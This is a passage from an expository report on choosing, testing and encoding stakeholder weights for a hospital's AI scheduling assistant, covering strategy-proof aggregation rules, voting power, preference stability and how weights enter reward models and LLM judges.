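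A hospital with only three parties could give up the consensual property instead. Young (1994), in *Social Justice and Individual Choice*, proposes that each of n people gets 1/n of the total to divide among the others. The shares always add up to 1, and nobody can affect their own. But if all four of the hospital's parties thought the weights should be 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, Young's rule would give 0.45, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.11. Patients would get less than everyone thinks they deserve because they have to give away their own quarter of the total.

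Young tried the rule on the membership dues of IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. Fourteen researchers, one from each member country, each said what ratios would be fair between the other thirteen countries' dues. Russia was paying three times as much as Japan, and none of the researchers thought that should continue. All but one answered in small whole numbers and seem to have started from the existing dues. Young also suggests using the rule to set voting power in a new federation, with each state's delegates judging only the other states.

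### What impartiality leaves open

Under an impartial rule, no party can raise its own weight by itself, but two parties can agree to raise each other's. Suppose managers report that the insurer deserves twice as much weight as patients or clinicians, and in return the insurer reports that managers deserve four times as much as either. Under the exact four-party rule, the managers' weight rises from 0.154 to 0.336 and the insurer's from 0.123 to 0.178. Policy B then wins by 0.13.

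Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations*, call impartial rules extremely susceptible to collusion and note that people may be biased or put little effort into their judgements. Under an impartial rule, a party loses nothing by being honest, but it also loses nothing by being careless. They cite a study in which students rated their teammates and the ratings were used to adjust each student's grade. Some team members agreed to give each other identical ratings, and the results suggested that gender and racial bias might have affected the scores.

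One proposed method adds a truth-telling score to each person's share, based on how well their report predicts what others report about the same colleague. It assumes that people know nothing useful beforehand about one another's abilities, which may suit strangers on a short project but not a hospital and its insurer. It would also give a party more weight for predicting other people's opinions well, which has little to do with how much its interests should count.

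An even more serious problem is that one stakeholder can change the decision without colluding with anyone. De Clippel and colleagues show that honesty is a safe strategy for anyone who cares only about their own share, but the insurer cares about which policy the hospital adopts, and it prefers B. Suppose that it reverses its report and claims that clinicians and managers each deserve four times as much weight as patients. Its own weight stays at 0.123, because under this rule its report can't affect its own weight, but the patients' weight falls from 0.493 to 0.242 and B wins by 0.17.

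Impartial division therefore works best when people want the share itself, as with money, or when nobody knows yet what the weights will be used to decide. The hospital could collect the reports before anyone drafts a policy. That would help less if managers and the insurer already expect to be on the same side whenever costs are at stake.

### Letting the weights choose the judges

Decision analysts who use the analytic hierarchy process ran into a related problem. If some members of a group should count more than others, someone has to rate the members and then decide how much each rater counts. Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group-Preference Aggregation Methods Employed in AHP*, proposed deriving the weights from members' opinions of one another, particularly for large groups that answer questionnaires.

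Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, explain the method. Each member proposes weights for the whole group. These lists become the columns of a matrix M, and the final weights w have to satisfy

w = M × w.

The weights are an average of everyone's proposals, each counted in proportion to its author's final weight. This avoids an endless series of raters weighting other raters. But Forman and Peniwati point out that it makes sense only if a member should have the same weight when judging other members as when making the group's decision. That is doubtful in the hospital. Patients may deserve half the weight because they have the most to lose, but that doesn't make them the best judges of how clinicians compare with managers.

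Parties can also gain under this method by overrating themselves. Suppose there are only two parties, patients and managers. Patients propose 0.6 for themselves and 0.4 for managers, and managers propose 0.3 for patients and 0.7 for themselves. The patients' weight has to satisfy w_P = 0.6 × w_P + 0.3 × (1 − w_P), which gives 0.43. If managers now claim 0.9 for themselves, the patients' weight falls to 0.2, compared with 0.35 under a simple average. If managers claim all the weight, they get it, because each increase in their weight also makes their proposal count for more. Banning self-ratings would prevent this extreme result, but a party could still gain by giving high ratings to parties that rate it highly.

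### Why averages invite exaggeration

The other approach is to let people propose weights for their own party but find a safer way to combine the proposals. The food charity project in Pittsburgh averaged participants' proposed shares, which is safe only if nobody exaggerates.

Suppose a patient, a clinician and a manager propose weights for their three parties, and the insurer takes no part.

| Proposal from | Patients | Clinicians | Managers |
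|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clinician | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Manager | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | **0.40** | **0.23** | **0.37** |

One way to measure the manager's dissatisfaction is to add up the gaps between the result and the manager's own proposal. The gaps are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.33, which total 0.67. If the manager instead reports (0, 0, 1), the mean becomes (0.37, 0.17, 0.47) and the total gap from what the manager really wants falls to 0.53. The patient and the clinician can exaggerate in the same way, and the final average may then reflect little more than who exaggerated most.

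People seem to respond to this incentive. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, cite an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann that compared the mean with a median-based rule. People mostly voted for extremes under the mean but often voted sincerely under the median-based rule, although that rule isn't fully incentive-compatible either.

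Medians help because making an extreme answer more extreme doesn't change them. A manager who wants 0.7 when the median is 0.2 gains nothing by asking for 1. But separate medians for each party's weight rarely add up to 1. Here the medians are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which total 0.9, and scaling them up to total 1 could give people a reason to exaggerate again.

### Phantom votes

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solved this by adding imaginary votes called phantoms. With n people there are n + 1 phantoms, which all start at 0 and gradually move up. At each moment, the rule takes, for each party, the median of the real proposals and the phantoms. These medians rise as the phantoms do, and the rule stops when they add up to 1. Freeman and colleagues call rules of this kind moving-phantom rules. They differ in how the phantoms move.

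In the independent-markets rule, the phantoms are always evenly spaced, at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt. (Any phantom that would pass 1 stays there.) With three people and t = 0.2, they stand at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The medians are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which is too little. At t = 0.25 the phantoms are at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the sorted votes are:

| Party | Real and phantom votes in order | Median |
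|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0, 0.1, 0.25, **0.5**, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Clinicians | 0, 0.2, 0.2, **0.25**, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Managers | 0, 0.2, 0.2, **0.25**, 0.5, 0.7, 0.75 | 0.25 |

The medians add up to 1, so they are the weights. If the manager changes their votes for patients, clinicians and managers from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0, 0, 1), none of the votes crosses a median, so the weights stay the same.

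A lie can change the result, but not in the liar's favour. Suppose the manager reports (0, 0.3, 0.7). If the phantoms didn't move, the clinicians' median would rise to 0.3, which is further from the 0.2 the manager wants. The weights would total 1.05, so the phantoms have to move down, and the weights become (0.47, 0.30, 0.23). The manager's total gap grows from 0.90 to 0.93.

The general proof has the same two steps. First, with the phantoms fixed, a false report can only push medians away from what the person wants. Then, moving the phantoms to restore the total may push some medians back toward it, but by no more than the first step pushed them away.

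Freeman and colleagues also describe the independent-markets rule in a more intuitive way. Each person gets one credit per party and may spend all, part or none of it on that party. The weights are proportional to the credits each party receives. Everyone spends to bring the weights as close as possible to their own proposal, and the final weights are those at which nobody wants to change their spending. In the example, the patient spends one credit on patients and one on clinicians, the clinician spends one on patients, and the manager spends one on managers. Patients therefore receive two credits, and clinicians and managers one each, which gives the same weights as the phantoms. Because the rule in effect already exaggerates each person's proposal as far as that helps them, they have no reason to exaggerate it themselves.

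### Proportional weights and wasted agreement

The independent-markets rule is also proportional in a limited sense. If each voter wants to give all the weight to one party, each party's weight equals its share of the votes. With 6 votes for patients, 3 for clinicians and 1 for managers, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

This matters because another incentive-compatible rule, which minimises the total gap between the weights people want and the weights chosen, can ignore large minorities. If 100 people want all the weight to go to patients and 99 want it all to go to clinicians, that rule gives it all to patients.

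However, the weights still depend heavily on who gets a vote. If voters are completely selfish and each claims all the weight for their own side, an incentive-compatible and proportional rule gives each party a weight equal to its share of the voters. If the hospital asks one such person from each of its four parties, every party gets 1/4. If five of eight voters represent patients, patients get 5/8.

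The independent-markets rule can also produce weights that everyone agrees are worse than some alternative. Suppose one person proposes (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another proposes (0.8, 0, 0.2). Both want patients to have 0.8, but the rule gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Each would be closer to their own proposal with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A rule is called Pareto optimal if it never leaves room for such an improvement. Freeman and colleagues proved that no moving-phantom rule can be both proportional and Pareto optimal when there are enough parties. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) extended this result to all incentive-compatible rules when there are more than two parties and people judge results by the total gap from their own proposals.

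Newer rules reduce the loss. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the final weights overlap with each person's proposal. Its UtilProp rule always gives at least as much total overlap as any other proportional moving-phantom rule, including independent markets. With four parties, the total can still fall to two thirds of the maximum, but no proportional rule can guarantee more for every possible group of voters.

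Cembrano and colleagues also tried a stronger form of proportionality that applies even when people split their support. It requires that the final weights can be divided into equal portions, one per person, with each portion going only to parties whose final weight is no more than that person wanted. No incentive-compatible rule can guarantee this while treating all parties alike, so a hospital has to choose between this stronger protection for minorities and protection against lying.

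### Distance from the average

Caragiannis and colleagues ask how far the result of an incentive-compatible rule can be from the mean of honest proposals. They treat the mean as fair because it lets each person allocate an equal share of the total. They measure the distance by adding up the gaps between the two sets of weights, which gives at most 2.

For two parties, no incentive-compatible rule can guarantee a result less than 1/2 away from the mean. Suppose one person wants (1, 0) and another wants (0.5, 0.5). The mean is (0.75, 0.25), but the independent markets rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which differs by 0.25 on each weight, for a total distance of 1/2. If the mean were used instead, the second person could get the same result by reporting (0, 1).

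For three parties, Caragiannis and colleagues designed a rule that keeps the weights within a distance of about 2/3 from the mean, while under independent markets that distance can reach 0.686 or more. They also proved that for m parties no moving-phantom rule can guarantee a distance below 1 − 1/m. For the hospital's four parties, that limit is 3/4.

De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, looked for better rules outside the moving-phantom family. They found new incentive-compatible rules but proved that the same limit applies to every incentive-compatible rule that treats all people alike, treats all parties alike and whose weights never jump when a proposal changes slightly. At a distance of 3/4, 3/8 of the total weight goes to different parties than under the mean. These figures are worst cases, and in the example with the patient, the clinician and the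 manager, the distance is only 0.23.

### When people care about something else

All these guarantees assume that people judge weights by adding up the gaps between the weights they wanted and the weights chosen. Brandt and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. By that measure, someone who wants to divide conference time among three countries as 10%, 40% and 50% would consider 0%, 45% and 55% a fairly good result, even though the first country gets no time. In the hospital, cutting the insurer's weight from 0.1 to 0 would count as no worse than cutting the patients' weight from 0.5 to 0.4.

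Brandt and colleagues also consider people who judge a result by whichever party gets the smallest fraction of the weight they wanted for it. For example, the person who proposed (0.8, 0.2, 0) saw patients get 0.6, or 75% of the desired weight. If this person instead reports (0.82, 0.18, 0), the result becomes (0.62, 0.18, 0.2). Patients then get 77.5% of the desired weight and clinicians 90%, so the smallest fraction rises from 75% to 77.5% and the person benefits from lying.

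For people with these preferences, Brandt and colleagues show that a different rule, which maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction, is incentive-compatible, fair and Pareto optimal. The formula resembles Nash's bargaining solution but is used here to combine opinions about weights. The hospital would have to know which kind of preferences its participants have, and these may differ from person to person.

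Stakeholder weights are also hard to elicit honestly because people may care more about the decision than about the weights. With the honest weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), policies A and B tie. The manager's false report of (0, 0.3, 0.7) changes the weights to (0.47, 0.30, 0.23), which are further from the manager's preferred weights but make B win by 0.02. A manager who wants B will accept the wrong weights to get it. Here too, the hospital should collect proposals before people know which policies the weights will decide, and use the same weights for many decisions so that a lie that helps with one may hurt with another.

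### Honest but unfair

Even a rule that made everyone honest would only reveal what they think the weights should be. The manager who proposes 0.7 for managers may sincerely believe that running the hospital is its most important job. Students whose ratings of their teammates were affected by racial bias may also have reported exactly what they thought. Neither impartial division nor a phantom rule separates sincere prejudice from well-founded judgement.

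Agreement doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose the hospital lists its cleaners as a party but gives them no vote, and the patients, clinicians, managers and insurer all sincerely think the cleaners deserve no weight. The independent-markets rule then gives the cleaners none. Impartial division would do the same even if the cleaners could vote, because it ignores what they think of their own claim.

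## Testing a set of weights before it is adopted

The hospital can check a set of weights before the scheduling assistant uses them. The easiest check comes first because, for some decisions, it makes the others unnecessary.

### Finding the weight at which the decision changes

Write p for the patients' weight and let the other three parties share the rest equally. Those parties lose 0.3 on average under policy A, so A's lead over B is

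0.4 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.7 × p − 0.3.

A wins when p, the weight on patients, exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43). If all defensible values of p lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the board can adopt A without agreeing on an exact figure. The weights fail this test if the defensible range includes 3/7.

The threshold changes if the other parties share the remaining weight unequally. If it all goes to the insurer, which hardly minds evening clinics, A wins once patients have a weight above 0.2. If it all goes to the managers, patients need more than 5/9, or about 0.56. Between 0.2 and 0.56, the board also has to consider how the other parties' weights compare.

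The utilities are estimates too, so the hospital should also vary them. A board that gave patients a weight of 0.45 and the other parties equal shares would choose A if the patients' gain were close to 0.4, but B if it were below 0.37.

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. Pape (2017), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, describes preference programming, a set of techniques for ruling out options before a group has settled its numbers. Suppose the board agrees only that patients should have at least half the weight and that managers should have no more than clinicians. Because A's lead is a weighted sum, its lowest value must occur at one of the corners of the permitted range:

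| Patients | Clinicians | Managers | Insurer | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.15 |

Option A never loses, so the board can choose it without agreeing on anything else. When many options remain, Pape suggests first discussing the disagreement that would rule out the most options if settled.

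Pape also reports that in a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, participants adopted the median they had been shown for 31 of 35 options. Those were scores rather than weights, but if a chair opens by suggesting a weight of 0.5 for patients, the group may well adopt it.

A scheduling assistant makes thousands of decisions, each with its own threshold. The hospital could rerun 500 past decisions with the highest and lowest defensible weights for each party. If 480 come out the same every time, the board only needs to argue about the other 20.

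### Measuring voting power

When a party's weight is its number of votes, that weight can be a poor measure of its influence. Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, measured a voter's power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that voter could change the result by switching sides. To compare voters, analysts usually divide each voter's count of such combinations by the sum of all voters' counts, which gives the Banzhaf index.

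This example uses the weights that participants in the Pittsburgh food charity project proposed, and assumes that each group votes as a bloc and a simple majority wins. For each group, there are eight possible combinations of yes and no votes among the other three.

| Group | Weight | Combinations in which it decides | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 6 of 8 | 1/2 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 2 of 8 | 1/6 |
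| Volunteers | 19% | 2 of 8 | 1/6 |
| Donors | 11% | 2 of 8 | 1/6 |

The staff decide the result unless the other three groups all vote the same way. Donors decide it only when the staff oppose both recipients and volunteers, which makes the vote 46 to 43 before the donors' 11 are added. Recipients and volunteers can each also decide it only when the staff oppose the other two groups, so a weight of 11% gives a group as much power as a weight of 24%.

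A party can have votes but no power even when nobody holds a majority. If patients, clinicians and managers each held 30% of the votes and the insurer held 10%, the insurer could never change the result, because any two of the larger parties would have a majority without it and one of them plus the insurer would have only 40%. New York's highest court worried that small towns would lose their influence in this way. Banzhaf recounts that the court adopted some of his arguments and required county boards to support their weighted voting plans with computer analyses.

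Like Penrose's square-root rule, the index assumes that people choose sides at random. If the charity's recipients and volunteers always voted together, there would be three blocs with 46%, 43% and 11%. Any two could win, so each would have a third of the power, and the donors' share would double. Banzhaf accepts that actual influence depends on such alliances, but wants to measure the inequality built into the rules. A hospital should probably calculate the index both with and without likely alliances, since it may already know that managers and the insurer tend to agree about costs.

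These results hold for majority voting but not for the Borda rule when there are more than two options. In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) compared voting rules for a committee whose three groups have 6, 5 and 3 votes. The groups can rank three candidates in 216 combinations. For each combination, the researchers changed one group's ranking at a time and checked whether the winner changed. They scaled the results from 0, for a group that never affects the winner, to 1, for a dictator.

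| Rule | 6 votes | 5 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borda, three candidates | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Most first places, three candidates | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Most head-to-head wins, three candidates | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An earlier paper, *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017), also concludes that decisions can be much more sensitive to weights under the Borda rule than under the other two. Because the charity uses the Borda rule and usually has many organisations to choose from, its 24% weight should normally give more influence than its 11% weight.

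Weights fail the power test when a party has votes but no power, or when the voting rule removes a difference in power that the board intended. The board can then change the rule or adjust the weights until they produce the influence it wants. The board can skip this test for a weighted sum of interests, because that method involves no voting.

### Checking how often a minority prevails

Some AI designs average people's priorities instead of counting votes. The best-known example came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers then proposed estimating how much weight each participant gave each criterion, averaging those weights, and having the car follow the average.

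Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed how this affects a minority. They assumed two groups, each with members who all agree with one another, and counted only the cases in which the groups prefer different options. Even when everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population, and its share of wins shrinks as the groups' views move further apart.

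To see why, picture each group's list of criterion weights as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction affects choices, because doubling every weight leaves every ranking the same. Feffer and colleagues give all the arrows the same length and assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. If the angle between two arrows is θ degrees, the groups then disagree in θ/180 of all cases. The average arrow lies between them, and the minority wins a share of disputes equal to

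(angle between the majority's arrow and the average) / θ.

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

When the minority's arrow points nearly opposite to the majority's, adding the two mostly shortens the majority's arrow and barely turns it. The minority therefore gets the least of what it wants when its disagreement with the majority is strongest.

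Strategic reporting makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. So if the two sides reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 30%, such a point exists only if the angle is below about 155°, and with a minority of 45%, only if it is below about 125°.

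Real groups are less uniform than this, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't disappear when members disagree. The result is also relevant to the heart-transplant study, which scaled each person's list of criterion weights to the same length, in this sense, before averaging the lists.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each criterion weight removes the incentive to lie in the two-group case, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person picked at random gives the minority its exact share on average, and nobody gains by lying, but it ignores everyone else and leaves much to chance. The hospital could reduce the role of chance by drawing a new person for each decision, but two patients with identical needs might then get different treatment.

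To run this test, the hospital would collect cases in which one party wants something different from the others and count how often the system sides with that party. If the weights apply to opinions, and clinicians have 25% of the weight but win only 5% of their disputes, the weights have failed. If the weights apply to interests, the count alone can mislead. The insurer may lose nearly every dispute because it has little at stake in each, which is how a weighted sum should work. So the hospital should also add up each party's gains and losses over all the cases and check whether any party keeps bearing large losses.

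### Asking the same people again

Weights that pass all these tests can still depend on the day people were asked for them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. The patients and their details were in a different order each time. They analysed data from 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

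People changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every detail favoured the same patient. People who took longer over the repeated pairs were slightly less consistent, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the changes.

The instability also affected AI models trained to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. For the least stable group, its error rate generally rose as the number of questions between the training answers and the test increased.

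An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed in about 80% of cases, only slightly more than the figure of about 74% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule perfectly agreed in only about 88% of cases.

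In the same study, 53% of answers to one repeated pair favoured the first patient, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. The result could easily have gone the other way, so a single survey would have been weak evidence of what the group wanted.

The hospital could ask its board for weights again two weeks later, listing the parties in a different order and not showing the earlier answers. A change in the patients' weight from 0.5 to 0.7 wouldn't matter for A and B. If the other parties share the rest equally, a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would be a failure because it crosses the threshold.

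The right response depends on why the answer changed. Averaging the two answers makes sense if the board member was tired, but the later answer is better if they had thought again about what evening shifts do to nurses. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, which could mean either fatigue or a clearer view of what matters. They conclude that choices alone can't show which it is, so the hospital should ask people for their reasons. Their study lasted only days and used members of the public, so it can't show how much a hospital board's views would change over a year.

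### Trying a second method and a different grouping

The board should also set the weights by a second method, preferably one with different weaknesses. Swing weighting and choices between cases make a good pair, because people think about numbers in the first and examples in the second. The weights fail this test if the two methods lead to different decisions, as dividing points and swing weighting did for the board member earlier.

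When a person's trained model and written rule give different results, examining the cases where they differ is better than averaging the results, which would hide the disagreements. Lee and colleagues did this with participants from a food charity who had both trained a model and written a rule. They asked each participant to answer 50 new pairs, then reviewed every pair on which the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Among the 14 people with complete results, the trained model predicted the new answers better for ten, the written rule for three, and the two tied for one. For one volunteer, the trained model was right 56% of the time and the written rule 80%.

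Using both methods also helped people notice their own inconsistencies. Another volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but while writing a rule realised that size shouldn't count at all.

Regrouping tests whether the decision depends on how the parties are divided. The hospital should split and merge the parties in every reasonable way and recalculate the result each time. If the decision changes even though nobody's interests have, the grouping is affecting how much weight those interests receive.

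Fixing each party's total before splitting it solves this for a weighted sum, but not for voting power. Suppose the charity's staff split into two blocs, each with 23% of the votes. The five blocs then have 24%, 23%, 23%, 19% and 11%. Any three blocs can win and no two can, so each has a fifth of the power. The staff's combined share of power falls from 1/2 to 2/5, although they still hold 46% of the votes.

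Splitting a group can also reveal members who lose even though the group gains on average. Patients gain 0.4 on average from policy A, but it could be that 80% of them gain 0.55 and the other 20% lose 0.2. If the same 20% lose in most decisions, raising the weight of patients as a whole may leave that 20% worse off.

### Showing people what the weights would do

Few people can judge whether 0.15 is the right weight for managers, but most can judge a schedule produced with that weight. The hospital should therefore finish by showing each party a sample of the decisions the proposed weights would produce, including some that go against that party.

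Lee and colleagues showed participants graphs of their own model and each group's average model, then let them try the finished system on sample donations. For each recommended organisation, the screen showed its Borda score as a share of the maximum and its average rank from each group. A participant could see, for example, that volunteers had ranked an organisation highly but donors had not.

Any set of weights will disappoint someone when interests conflict, so a party's complaint that it lost doesn't mean the weights have failed. It is more serious if clinicians point out that a schedule leaves one nurse alone on a ward, or if patients say the hospital has misjudged how much a cancelled appointment harms them. The hospital should address the first problem by setting a fixed limit on what the system may do, and the second by improving its estimate of utility, rather than by changing the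 weights.

Once people have seen the decisions, the hospital should ask for a reason that applies beyond the case in question before it changes any weight. It should then test the revised weights on decisions that nobody has seen, since weights adjusted to fix twenty familiar cases may do badly on the next twenty.

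## Carrying the weights into an AI system

Once the hospital has chosen and tested its weights, it has to make the scheduling assistant apply them. It can adjust the training data, combine several reward models, count votes for each decision, or write the weights into the model's instructions. The method it chooses determines what an auditor can check later.

### Weights in the training data

Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 comparisons between schedules: 600 from patients, 300 from clinicians, 60 from managers and 40 from the insurer. To give the parties weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, it counts each comparison from a patient or clinician 0.83 times and each one from a manager or the insurer 2.5 times. Sortition-weighted training adjusts the data in a similar way.

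An auditor can recalculate these multipliers from the dataset, but they show only what went into training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), reports that with unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score, standard training ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule, so the weights apply to opinions, and the ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

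Language models usually write those answers, and they often produce several versions of the same one. A second wording of policy B could therefore make B beat A, just as adding policy C did in the earlier Borda example. One remedy is to count an answer less if it has many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to qualify as near-duplicates.

Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. If patients held 0.52 of the votes and agreed with each other, they would win every comparison, and the model would learn nothing from the other 0.48.

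Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they can't set each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer and the trained model still gives the other a higher score. So the hospital could have the right shares in its data and still get an assistant that doesn't apply them.

### Reward models, votes and instructions

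The hospital could instead train one reward model per party and use a weighted sum of their scores to train the assistant. An auditor can then read the weights, see how each party's model scored any schedule, and recalculate the total with other weights. The models' scales also need checking, because if the patients' scores typically vary by 4 points and the clinicians' by 1, patients have four times as much influence relative to clinicians as the stated weights suggest.

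A weighted sum can also rank the options directly when a decision comes up. The United States recently adopted such a score for allocating donor lungs, according to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. The score combines patients' characteristics using criterion weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

If the system uses votes, as the one at the food charity in Pittsburgh does, the hospital can save all the ballots, recount them with different weights and calculate each party's voting power. But the ballots usually come from models of people, so an auditor should regularly compare them with what those people would choose.

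Written instructions take the least effort to set up but are the hardest option to verify. Anyone can read an instruction to give patients half the weight, but that doesn't show whether the model follows it. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues checked how closely models followed a simpler instruction about how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless referral.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratios when reasoning was turned off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 or 100. The hospital would be asking a model to apply four weights at once, which is probably harder than following one ratio.

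### The rule matters as much as the weights

Even if the assistant applies the right weights, the decision depends on how it combines them with the utilities. The weighted power mean covers a whole family of rules:

M = (sum of w_i × u_i^p)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more the rule favours parties that are badly off. When p is 1, the rule is the ordinary weighted sum. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the product of the parties' utilities, each raised to the power of that party's weight. This is a weighted Nash product with every party's no-deal utility set to 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off party. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this is the only family of rules that satisfies a certain set of reasonable conditions.

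The table gives patients a weight of 1/2 and each of the other parties 1/6. The last column shows how much weight patients would need for A to win if the other parties split the remaining weight equally.

| p | Score of A | Score of B | Patients' weight needed for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0.537 | 0.580 | 0.57 |
| −5 | 0.406 | 0.551 | 0.85 |
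| Worst-off party only | 0.300 | 0.500 | No weight below 1 is enough |

The decision changes from A to B when p falls below about −0.08. The managers are worst off under policy A, at 0.3, and the patients are worst off under policy B, at 0.5. A rule based only on the worst-off party therefore leads to B whatever the weights are, as long as every party's weight is above zero.

For small changes, the rule behaves like a weighted sum in which party i's weight is proportional to w_i × u_i^(p−1). If p is −1 and the hospital has adopted policy A, managers have an effective weight of 0.44 and patients 0.15, although their stated weights are 1/6 and 1/2. A value profile that lists the weights but not p therefore omits much of what determines the decision.

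Unlike a weighted sum, a rule with a lower p also requires the hospital to compare how well off the parties are. With p at −1, adding 0.2 to both of the managers' utilities raises A's score to 0.610 and B's to 0.594, so A wins.

The training data can also limit the choice of rule. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A plain sum ranks them equally, while the Nash product ranks the first higher. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't show which answer a more egalitarian rule should rank higher, because indifferent people and sharply divided people can produce the same totals. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

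A hospital that can't settle on p could compare the policies that different values lead to. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method for building a small portfolio of policies so that, for each of a wide range of rules, at least one policy does nearly as well as possible. Models trained with rules other than a weighted sum normally need retraining whenever someone changes the rule, and the paper also describes a way to train them with less computation. *Optimal Voting* (2026) takes a related approach to elections, using the power mean to compare voting rules by the welfare they produce on average.

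### Finding p by asking questions

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) present a way to elicit p in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, a paper from AAMAS, a conference on AI agents. They assume that the weights are already known. They describe outcomes by each party's loss, so the scale of p runs the other way. When p is 1, the rule adds up the weighted losses, and higher values of p put more emphasis on the largest loss.

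In the hospital example, suppose a party's loss is 1 minus its utility. With half the weight on patients, A has the smaller combined loss when p is below about 1.7, and B does when p is above that. A board member who chooses A therefore rules out every p above about 1.7. The next question uses a pair of outcomes that splits the remaining range, and questioning continues until the range is small enough.

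Becquey and colleagues proved that this search needs few questions. In their experiments it took 10 or fewer on average and never more than 25. But they tested it on language models rather than people, and the results depended on where the search began. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models ended up close to a plain sum when the search started at p = 1, but tended to be more egalitarian when it started from the rule that counts only the largest loss. The researchers suspect that the models' answers followed whatever the first questions seemed to imply, and they suggest mixing in random dilemmas to reduce this effect. A hospital could also run the search from both ends and reject the results if they differ.

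Pardeshi and colleagues instead estimate p from past decisions, and can estimate the weights at the same time. They tested this with utilities that the Pittsburgh project had estimated for 18 stakeholders. They set p and the weights, simulated the resulting decisions, and checked whether their program could recover the values they had set. It generally could when the data were plentiful and not too noisy, but its estimates of p varied more when the true value was negative.

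One decision can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of p. If the hospital chose B, it may have added up utilities with a weight of 0.4 for patients, or it may have used a p of −1 with a weight of 0.5. Telling these apart takes many decisions, including some in which one party does very badly.

### Judges whose weights drift

Developers often use an LLM judge to provide the training signal. Zheng and colleagues tested whether such a judge weights the parties consistently. They started with five real requests for travel plans and made versions of each for two, three, five and eight travellers. For each version they prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan, for a total of 60.

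They then reworded each plan in 55 ways without changing the itinerary or how well it met anyone's needs. Some rewordings changed the order in which the plan discussed the travellers, while others moved evidence around, paraphrased the text or changed its formatting. Three language models scored every version from 1 to 10 and scored each original five times.

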